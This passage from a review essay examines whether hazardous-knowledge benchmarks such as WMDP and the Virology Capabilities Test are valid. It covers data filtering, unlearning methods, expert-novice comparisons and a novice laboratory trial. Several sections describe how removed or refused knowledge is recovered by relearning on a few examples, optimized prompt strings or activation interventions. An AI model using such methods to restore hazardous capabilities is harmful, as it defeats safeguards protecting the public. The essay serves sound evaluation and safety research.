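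This experiment has the same problem as the tomato virus example, because a bad choice of papers would have shaped both the filter and the questions. The experiment shows that WMDP detects whether a model was trained on material like WMDP's sources, but comparing these models can't show whether that material is what an attacker would need.

WMDP also had some influence on the high group. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the benchmark, and they included extra scientific text partly to give it a strong score. These choices made a visible gap more likely, since the benchmark can't distinguish two models that both score at chance. They did not determine which group would score higher, because the filtered models were trained on the same mixture apart from the removed documents and could have reached 50% too.

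Specialists who had not worked on WMDP could design a more independent filter. They could list the knowledge an attacker would need and collect example documents without using WMDP's papers or questions. If a model trained on the data left after filtering still did badly on WMDP, the benchmark would be consistent with the specialists' own judgment of what is hazardous.

The filter also removed much more than hazardous material. On a test collection that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant. That second figure is probably much lower on the web, because relevant documents made up more than a third of the test collection and must be far rarer on the web. The blocklist includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells". With the strong filter, it removed 8.42% of about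 410 million web documents, or nearly 35 million.

The filtered models were therefore also trained on much less harmless biology, and WMDP might have separated them from the unfiltered model by measuring that difference. The same ambiguity arose with RMU and introductory virology. Resolving it would take a matched negative control, such as a model trained on data with as much harmless biology removed but the hazardous biology kept.

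### A hacking score that fell from 90.5% to 81%

Developers have started to remove hazardous material from the training of much larger models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to let anyone download. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and training tasks but kept its general coding skills.

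Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

Without the in-house test, the removal of training data shows only that the released model had less opportunity to learn hacking than the version trained on all the data. That is enough to put the two versions in different groups for a known-groups check, and the in-house test ranks them as expected. But one pair of models is very little evidence, since a test that ranked models at random would get the order right half the time.

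The score gives an estimate of how much ability the model lost, which the removal alone does not show. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, though the loss looks small as a share of tasks solved. Reuters also quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could not check this from the training data and had to compare its model with others. On its test, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. These uses of the score assume that the test is valid, so they can't also serve as evidence for its validity.

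Kimi K3 shows why the models in such a comparison have to be alike in other ways. Nobody has reported similar cuts to its training, so a rule based only on those cuts would put K3 and the uncut K3.1 Pro in the high group and the released model in the low group. The released model scores below the uncut version but far above K3, so the AUC would be 0.5. The test would look worthless because the rule doesn't account for Moonshot's other improvements between the two generations.

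It is also unclear how much of the model's training the cuts cover. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' size that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the released model may have been trained on plenty of cyberattack material before the cuts began. "Trained without cyberattack material" would then describe only its last stage of training, and the label "low" would mean that it was trained on less of this material than its twin, rather than on none.

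### When training history gives the wrong label

A model can gain knowledge that its developers tried to keep out, because filters miss documents. Even a small share of missed documents can matter in a large collection. If the web data had contained a million documents on the target topics, a filter that caught 98% would have left 20,000, nearly as many as the papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

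Models can also work out facts that no document in their training data states. One that has read about several related viruses may correctly guess how another behaves. A skilled programmer can often find security flaws without having studied hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% may partly reflect that kind of general skill. The problem probably grows as models improve. O'Brien and colleagues brought a small model down to chance on the fill-in test, but they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. A stronger model might have worked out more of the missing facts.

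Errors of this sort usually make a benchmark look worse than it is. Suppose a benchmark perfectly separates models with the knowledge from models without it, but a share e of the low group has picked up the knowledge anyway. Those models do as well as the high group, so they outscore it in half of their comparisons, and the AUC drops to 1 − e/2. If 20% of the low group is mislabeled, the perfect benchmark gets an AUC of 0.9. A circular definition instead raises the AUC of a worthless benchmark toward 1. An evaluator who must accept some error in the groups should therefore prefer an imperfect training record to a rule that uses the score. The exception is a filter made from the benchmark's own sources, because its errors can make the benchmark look better than it is.

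Training history also reflects only what a model can answer without outside information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer. A model in the low group may still be dangerous if someone connects it to a search engine, though that person could also search without the model.

The invented authors avoid most of these problems only because they are so unlike a real hazard. Nobody can deduce a fictional novelist's birthplace from general knowledge, so a model that never read the answer doesn't have it. Each fact is also a separate item that a model can memorize and repeat, whereas helping to fix a failed laboratory procedure requires combining many facts and adapting them to the case. The right answer then has no fixed wording for Extraction Strength to measure. Dorna and colleagues caution that benchmarks such as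 TOFU may not reflect how models learn and forget in practice. Their 0.95 for Truth Ratio is good evidence that it detects memorized facts in a small model, but much weaker evidence about any measure of a dangerous skill.

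## Checking whether a low-scoring model has lost the knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has, whereas filtering keeps the model from learning it. An unlearned model therefore belongs in the low group only if the removal worked, and its benchmark score can't show whether it did. Researchers have instead trained the model a little more to see whether the knowledge comes back, asked for the answers in a different format, or compared the model's activations with those of a retain-only model.

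### What a low score can hide

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on hazardous topics. This is ordinary safety training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge. The copy scored 27.9% on WMDP's biology questions, 2 points lower than a copy trained with the unlearning method RMU. It scored this low even though they counted the most probable of the four letters as its answer, so that a refusal would not hide an answer. A score cutoff would put both copies in the low group.

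*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proved that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that knowledge is gone. For any unlearned model, one can build a second model that gives the same outputs for every input, but whose hidden layer also contains everything the first model's hidden layer contained before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. Any test of the outputs gives both models the same score, even if the first has lost the knowledge and the second has all of it. In a simpler case, deleting an image classifier's output unit for one class reduces its accuracy on that class to zero but leaves its hidden layers unchanged.

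The proof doesn't show that real unlearned models are like this. As with GUARD-IT, the difference matters only to someone who holds the model's weights.

Real models with the same score differ in how much knowledge can be recovered. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions of a model that had nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material after one of two unlearning procedures. After the same further training, versions from one procedure consistently regained less accuracy than versions from the other.

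### Most of the score returns after ten examples

Relearning means briefly training an unlearned model further to see whether the removed knowledge returns. Łucki and colleagues tried it on three altered copies of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| Copy of Zephyr-7B | Before relearning | After five forget-set examples | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
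| Unlearned with RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The five-example figures are the original paper's best results. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 62.4% to five examples from the retain set, but the original paper says the examples came from the forget set. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because ten retain-set examples worked almost as well.

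Five examples restored 94% of the accuracy that the RMU copy had lost. It answered about 414 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, and five examples can't have contained that many answers. The NPO copy regained only half to two thirds of the accuracy it had lost. More of its knowledge may have been removed, or the knowledge may have been harder to recover.

Later work with other models and methods mostly agrees with these 2024 results. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods, including RMU, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0% after unlearning, but training on a tenth of them raised accuracy on the rest to more than 60% in the worst case. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school arithmetic problems. Its WMDP biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original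 model. Arithmetic problems don't teach biology, so the model must have retained most of whatever produces the right answers.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes one exception, a method called JensUn. Researchers used it to remove facts on five topics from a model, then retrained the model on two of the topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. With a rival method also designed to resist relearning, accuracy on the forgotten facts climbed back to 58%.

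Most of the WMDP results measure the recovered knowledge with another WMDP score, which limits their use in validating the benchmark. A test of how easily a model processes prose about viruses could show the same fall and recovery, so the 62.4% is not independent evidence that the model has hazardous knowledge. It does refute the circular argument by its own standard, because anyone who concludes from a WMDP score of 29.9% that a model lacks the knowledge should conclude from 62.4% that the model has it, and five examples are too few to have taught it.

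### When the test supplies the answers

Feng and colleagues object that recovery tests can add knowledge to a model as well as reveal what it already has. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's fictitious authors were created, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on questions about other TOFU authors then rose significantly. This can't have been recovered knowledge, because the model had never been trained on information about them. Presumably it had learned patterns in how the questions or their correct options were written. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might easily mistake it for returning knowledge.

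They make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had raised the RMU copy's score to 53.9% by placing one fixed string of 100 tokens before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry up to

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so supplying the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

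The string could therefore, in principle, hold about as much information as the answers it seemed to recover.

The calculation shows how much information the string could hold, but not what information it held. Łucki and colleagues searched for the string using only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Any information it held about the other answers would have had to come from the models used in the search. Feng and colleagues show that this can happen. They used a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorized the test to find a string that raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the string can't have reversed it. The string may have carried hints about the answers or helped the model use what it already knew.

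The same doubt applies to another of Łucki and colleagues' results. They intervened on the RMU copy's activations, without further training, and it scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model. But the intervention drew on the original model, which had the knowledge. Versions that used only the unlearned model reached at most 54.6%. That is still far above 29.9%, and it is better evidence of what remained in the unlearned copy.

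The objection is weakest when the model is trained on unrelated material. The questions in Feng and colleagues' study were about authors from one artificial dataset with a common style, so training on questions about some authors could well help with questions about others. Arithmetic problems seem much less likely to teach a model enough virology to raise its score by over 40 points, but this is only an intuition, and the size of the effect can be measured.

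### Relearning beside a retain-only model

One check is to compare the unlearned model's gain from further training with that of a retain-only model given exactly the same training, as Dorna and colleagues did. The retain-only model never had the knowledge, so its gain must come from the training or the test format. If it gains 10 points and the unlearned model gains 35, the extra 25 suggest that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

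In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made an especially clear comparison of this kind. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. Any test of its answers would have suggested that it had lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

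The experiment also included a third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. So the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly because its old weights still contained something useful for Korean, not because of the imitation training. The result was the same when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division.

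The advantage in relearning can be small enough to miss without a control model that never had the knowledge. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that first learned one language and then switched to another. Models that had lost German relearned it to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered it (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). Testing only the models that once knew German would have shown only that they could learn it.

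A retain-only model also sets a high standard for success. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares several unlearning methods on TOFU by how quickly the forgotten answers return. Its own method, DareU, resisted relearning better than the older methods tested, but not as well as the retain-only model, which was retrained without the facts.

O'Brien and colleagues' models already provide this kind of comparison for hazardous biology. Training on Wikipedia text raised the circuit-broken model's scores but not the filtered models'. Łucki and colleagues' RMU copy of Zephyr-7B recovered 32.5 points, but they had no filtered version to train alongside it, so nobody knows how many of those points a filtered version would also have gained.

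One retain-only model may not be enough, because two training runs on the same data don't produce identical models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this with small models and made-up facts. Repeating the retraining changed a model's log-probability for a fact by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. They also tested their retain-only models against a set of fixed thresholds for successful unlearning. Although these models had never seen the facts, they met every threshold in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend retraining several models and checking whether the unlearned one falls within their range.

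The result can also depend on the training material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget the full names of ten TOFU authors. At one stage of unlearning with gradient ascent, further training on other facts about the same authors brought back none of the names, however long it lasted, but training on questions of the same form about different authors restored them after a few updates. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name, and the new training material did not include those names, so the model had almost certainly kept them rather than guessed them. An evaluator who had used only the other facts about the same authors would have reported a successful removal.

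Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery goes up and down during training. A test at a fixed stopping point can miss the peak, so they tested after every step and reported the highest score. This makes hidden knowledge harder to miss, but the highest of many scores is partly due to luck, as with the best of 20 unlearning runs. The retain-only model therefore needs to be trained for the same number of steps, tested after each one, and judged by its highest score.

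### Letters, answer texts and free answers

A model can appear to recover in one answer format but not in another. The evaluator can take the most probable answer letter or compare the probabilities of the four answer texts, as in O'Brien and colleagues' fill-in test. The evaluator can also use free generation, in which the model writes its own answer and the evaluator checks it.

With the 100-token string in place, the RMU copy scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues judged what it wrote. The pattern was similar but milder after relearning. Letter scores returned to about their original level, but scores based on the answer texts often didn't, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

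So a recovered letter score may overstate what the model can tell a user. But part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the formats. Even O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which had nothing removed, did much worse on the fill-in test than on the standard questions. To measure how much knowledge is missing, an evaluator has to compare the altered model with the original in the same format. The 26.3% is also not a guessing rate, because a model that writes its own answer doesn't have a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

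Relearning can also restore a model's written answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, gave models 70 WMDP questions without the options and had a language model grade the replies. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 5.2 after relearning. With NPO, the average fell to 1 and rose to 5.08 after relearning. The grades reflect how relevant and useful a reply looked, so a fluent but wrong answer could still score well.

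The researcher behind the arithmetic experiment read some of the written answers to see whether they supported the letters chosen. The answers came from two Llama models, one unlearned with RMU and one with a variant of it, after an intervention on their activations had raised their letter scores. Only 40% of the RMU model's newly correct answers, and 47% of the variant's, came with reasoning that supported the chosen option. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the option, made no sense or was irrelevant.

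As a control, the researcher read answers that had been correct all along, and only 60% to 63% of those had supporting reasoning. Much of the nonsensical reasoning therefore came from the damaged models rather than the recovery. The intervention had raised the RMU model's score by 25.9 points. If 40% of that gain was genuine, the model still improved by about 10 points. The samples were small, so these percentages are rough.

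Formatting can also hide differences between models that score the same. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, looked at the first token that unlearned models produced. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four letters, but those were right about 40% of the time. ELM, another unlearning method, left a model that gave a letter 90% of the time and was right about 30% of the time. Jang and colleagues scored every other reply as a guess, worth 25%, so the overall results come out almost equal:

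- RMU: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%
- ELM: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 25% = 29.5%.

The RMU model may have replied properly mainly to the questions that least resembled its forget set, so the 40% doesn't show that it could answer 40% of all the questions. Taking the most probable letter as the answer, whatever the model wrote, gave about the same overall score, so the low score was not simply due to badly formatted replies.

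Jang and colleagues also reworded the questions in several ways and tested models unlearned with eight methods. One rewording brought the ELM model's score back up to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No rewording had a comparable effect on the other seven models. Four of those seven had also lost general ability, which may be why the rewordings didn't help them.

RMU was among the methods that withstood rewording, and Jang and colleagues call its removal of knowledge robust. But a few training examples almost completely reversed it, so a failed attempt to recover knowledge doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

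### The Unlearning Depth Score

Examining the model's internal activations avoids the question of answer format. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) introduced the Unlearning Depth Score. It runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when the unlearned model has no more of it than a retain-only model.

The method uses three models: the full model, which learned everything; a retain-only model; and the unlearned model. For each fact, it works as follows:

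1. Run the full model and record how probable it makes the correct answer.
2. Replace the full model's activations at one layer with those of the retain-only model, at the positions where it predicts the answer. Record the drop in the answer's log-probability, D_retain. A large drop means that the full model had information at that layer that the retain-only model lacks.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep only the layers where D_retain is above 0.05.
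4. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations and record the drop, D_unlearned. If the knowledge is still there, the full model can use it and the drop is small.
5. For each layer, divide D_unlearned by D_retain. Set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1.

The score for the fact is the average of these ratios, weighted by D_retain:

score = Σ (D_retain × ratio) / Σ D_retain.

Layers that hold more of the knowledge therefore count for more. The model's score is the average over all facts.

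Lee, Kim and Jo give an example in which the answer is "historical fiction". The unlearning method had trained the model to say that it didn't know. These are the figures for five of its layers:

| Layer | D_retain | D_unlearned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

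The weighted average is 0.862/4.249 = 0.20 for these five layers and 0.209 for all the layers that count, so most of the knowledge was still there. A simpler technique, the logit lens, passes each layer's activations directly to the model's output step. By that measure, the fact was 80% erased. The unlearning had changed how the layers represented the fact, so the output step could no longer read it, but the full model's later layers could.

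To validate the score, Lee, Kim and Jo used Dorna and colleagues' design of two pools of 30 models. The score separated the pools with an AUC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures. Truth Ratio came second with 0.947. The standard error is about 0.02, so the order of the top two could be due to chance. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest the cutoff that best separated the pools, 0.77, as a threshold for calling a model's knowledge erased.

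Training history determined the pools, so this validation is not circular in the way that a cutoff on WMDP scores is. But the score uses a retain-only model as its anchor, which gives it the same advantage that the KS-Test had in Chen and colleagues' work. That advantage doesn't guarantee success, since two other internal measures with the same kind of anchor reached only 0.648 and 0.712.

The larger gap is that neither pool contains an unlearned model. The AUC shows that the score can separate models that learned the facts from models that never did. But an evaluator needs to classify models that learned the facts and then went through unlearning, and nobody had independent labels for those.

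A one-billion-parameter model trained without 10% of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. The model trained without any of it scored exactly 1, but it was the anchor. These results suggest that the score rises with the number of missing facts. They don't show whether the score can detect a fact that unlearning has half removed.

A high score can also come from damage to the model. If an unlearning method fills a layer with noise, copying that layer into the full model will ruin the full model's answer, and the ratio will be 1 even if the knowledge could be restored. Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge that their score can't distinguish excessive unlearning from perfect unlearning. This is a particular concern for RMU, which is designed to push activations toward a meaningless value. When Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to their RMU copy, the best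 layer reached only 31.8% accuracy on WMDP biology. That result alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but training on five examples raised accuracy to 62.4%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method would help show whether a low-scoring model has lost the knowledge. They look for traces of the forgotten material at each layer and compare the result with the range across several models retrained without it. A model far above that range still contains hidden knowledge of the material. One far below it has lost more than it would have by never learning the material, yet the Unlearning Depth Score would give it a perfect 1.

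Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score only on TOFU's short, invented facts. Applying it to hazardous knowledge would require a matching set of three models, which rarely exists. O'Brien and colleagues' models nearly form such a set. The unfiltered model would serve as the full model, a filtered model as the anchor, and the circuit-broken model as the unlearned model.

### Which models leave the low group

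The clearest reason to move a model out of the low group is that it improves much more than a retain-only model after the same training. The circuit-broken model meets this standard. A low Unlearning Depth Score is also a good reason, at least for short facts, because it means the full model can still use what the unlearned model retained.

Without a retain-only model, the evaluator has to judge whether the new training could have supplied the answers. For the RMU copy of Zephyr-7B, ten retain-set examples are very unlikely to have supplied 400 correct answers. This copy should also be removed from the low group, though some doubt remains because the evidence is a multiple-choice score on WMDP. Written answers checked by specialists would remove much of that doubt.

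Other results don't settle which group the model belongs in. A letter score that rises only with an optimized string may reflect hints in the string, especially if the model still can't write the answers. A high Unlearning Depth Score may reflect damage. Failed attempts to recover the knowledge don't confirm that a model belongs in the low group either, but they are stronger evidence when the attempts are varied and a retain-only model responds in the same way. Yang and Yeung found that only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed their screen for leftover knowledge were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

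Moving even one model to the other group changes the known-groups result. WMDP separated Li and colleagues' three original models from their three RMU versions with an AUC of 1. If the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 31.2%, is moved to the high group, that group has four models and the low group has two, which scored 30.7% and 34.0%. The high-group model then scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC falls to 0.875. If relearning also moved the other two RMU versions, the low group would be empty and the AUC could not be calculated.

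## Human experts, novices and laboratory performance as criteria

People are easier to classify than unlearned models. A virologist's degree, job history and laboratory record exist before anyone writes a benchmark, whereas an evaluator has to work out what knowledge an unlearned model still has. An evaluator can give the same questions to virologists and to people with no training in biology, and see whether the virologists do better. Another criterion, which involves no questions, is how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help, since their results show how useful the model was.

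### Who counts as an expert

For its human baseline, *ABC-Bench* recruited biologists with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming, and the organizers checked their résumés. None of these criteria involved a score, so experts could qualify and still perform poorly. Their mean scores on the three tasks were low, at 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1.

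Credentials differ in how well they show laboratory skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares AI models with PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", and counts four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent. Someone with that background may know a lot about dangerous pathogens without ever having grown a cell. Years of laboratory work are better evidence of practical skill, though a person can spend ten years on one technique. A publication shows that an experiment worked, but if it has several authors, it doesn't show who performed the experiment. The best criterion is probably demonstrated laboratory work, such as a batch of cells that the person grew and another scientist checked.

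### Dropping the experts who score badly

Suppose a biologist with a PhD scores zero on ABC-Bench's DNA design task. He may not be much of an expert, but if researchers exclude him from the expert group because of that score, the definition of "expert" depends partly on the benchmark.

Selecting group members by their test scores can greatly inflate the AUC. If experts and novices have the same distribution of scores, the test is worthless for distinguishing them and its AUC is 0.5. If the evaluator keeps only the better-scoring half of the experts, a random remaining expert will outscore a random novice 75% of the time, so the AUC rises to 0.75. If she also removes the better-scoring half of the novices, on the grounds that they must have had some training, it rises to 1.

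ABC-Bench excluded two human submissions because they were incomplete, not because they scored badly. This rule is reasonable, but it is partly related to skill, since people who can't solve a task in the five hours allowed are more likely to submit an incomplete solution. The exclusions can't have mattered much. Even if both came from the smallest group, nine people with a mean of 0.20, adding them as zeros would lower the mean only to 0.16.

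### GPQA Diamond keeps what experts get right

Validation also becomes circular when the questions are chosen by how experts and novices answered them. GPQA, a general science test rather than a hazard benchmark, shows how this works. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. People were grouped by their training, so this 31-point gap is ordinary known-groups evidence.

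GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, each kept only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. If this rule is applied strictly, those experts must score 100% on the subset and those non-experts must score below 50%. Selecting questions this way is enough to widen the gap between the two groups from 31 points to more than 50.

The same rule can produce a gap between experts and non-experts who are equally able. In a hypothetical test, two experts and three non-experts try every question, and each person has a 50% chance of getting it right. Both experts will be right on about a quarter of the questions, and on about half of those, most of the non-experts will be wrong. The rule therefore keeps about one question in eight. The experts score 100% on these questions and the non-experts about 25%, but new groups of experts and non-experts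 would both average 50%.

GPQA is much better than that, because its experts were ahead before the questions were selected. Some of its questions surely reward expertise more than others, and the rule will tend to select those, along with questions the experts answered correctly by luck. New experts would therefore probably score somewhere between 65% and 100% on Diamond, and only testing them could show where. The rule is a sensible way to collect hard questions, and that use requires no claim about validity. But it would be a mistake to cite the Diamond gap as a second confirmation alongside the 65% and 34%.

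A smaller version of the problem affects the experts' score of 65%, which rises to 74% after discounting cases that the experts themselves later identified as faulty. The higher figure may be the better estimate of what experts know. But comparing it with the non-experts' 34% is uneven because only the experts' results were reviewed, much as discrepant analysis retests only some of the samples.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

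The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology, such as working out why an experiment failed. Marshall and colleagues' *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of when models refuse biological requests, describes the VCT as a step closer to laboratory work than tests of recall. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model's results.

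For the expert baseline in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts answered unfamiliar questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Each question listed four to ten statements, and an answer was correct only if it selected exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so these scores aren't comparable with the 25% chance level on WMDP.

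The experts scored 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the test to ten novices from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, who scored 5.1% without AI. On a sister test about human pathogens, the figures were 31.0% and 10.4%. Experts outscored novices on both tests, as expected.

Matching questions to specialties makes the gap between experts and novices harder to interpret. Experts answered the questions that suited them best, while novices had no specialty to match, so the gap measures how far specialists lead in their own fields. A virologist answering the whole test would probably lead by less. The matching isn't circular, though, because a virologist's specialty is determined by her career, not her score.

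It also matters whether the experts' answers affected which questions stayed in the test. The rule that experts must not have seen a question keeps its writer from being tested on it, but it would not stop the test makers from deleting questions after seeing the answers. The experts' score of 22.2% is some evidence that the test makers did not keep only the questions experts got right, as the Diamond rule does, because the score would then have been far higher. The low score could still be compatible with their having deleted questions that experts found easy. That would lower the expert baseline and make models look better by comparison, but it would tend to shrink the gap between experts and novices.

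When the novices had access to AI models, their score rose to 27.7%, above that of the experts. This doesn't count against the test, because the score reflects the combined performance of a novice and several models, and the novice's credentials aren't evidence of the models' knowledge. A check based on credentials has to use the unaided scores.

### What else experts have

Researchers in medical education have often validated their tests by showing that staff physicians outscore trainees. Critics within the field object that this adds very little evidence of validity, because the two groups differ in many ways that could explain the gap. A measure of age would also separate them. Virologists and philosophy graduates likewise differ in much besides hazardous knowledge. The virologists have read more technical prose, know where to search, and are probably more willing to spend half an hour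 on a question about cell culture, so a test of any of these would also favor them.

The critics accept that if virologists did no better than philosophers on a virology test, this would be informative, because it would mean the test was badly flawed. Experts have so many other advantages that even an invalid test would probably separate the groups. If an invalid test has a 0.8 chance of separating them, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability that the test is valid only from 0.5 to 0.54, but a failure lowers it to 0.2.

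A benchmark's failure to separate experts from novices is strong evidence against it only if the comparison could have detected a difference. With about a dozen people in each group, a good test can miss a real difference by chance. On DNA fragment design, ABC-Bench's experts averaged 0.33 and Zhang and colleagues' novices, working without AI, averaged 0.167, which is close enough that the two averages could easily have been equal.

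When a benchmark separates experts from novices, the result is stronger evidence of validity if the two groups are otherwise similar. GPQA's non-experts were skilled people with time and web access, so general ability and access to information explain less of the gap than they would with random members of the public. ABC-Bench's DNA task requires programming as well as biology, and the novices who tried it could program in Python. For a hazard benchmark, evaluators could compare virologists with biologists of the same age and rank who work on something harmless. If this lowered an invalid test's chance of separating the groups from 0.8 to 0.3, a success would raise the probability of validity to 0.76 instead of 0.54. However, two groups of biologists also differ less in hazardous knowledge, so the study would need more participants.

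### 153 novices in a laboratory

A person who answers questions about cell culture well can still fail to keep cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

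The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, all using a harmless virus, that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

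The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded. The table also shows the separate tasks, with the smaller figures taken from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
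|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest (P = 0.059), and it becomes significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, if the analysis excludes the 25 people who missed too many sessions. But people who are failing may be more likely to miss sessions, so this subset is somewhat like a group of experts with the low scorers removed. The AI group did get further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

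The trial had much less statistical power than its size suggests. When planning it, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

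*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks, and suggests that the models' own mistakes partly caused the result. It looked at the choice of DNA fragments, a step in the cloning task that requires no manual skill. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had ordered several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so the 41% doesn't show how the rest would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, and expect later trials to find more benefit.

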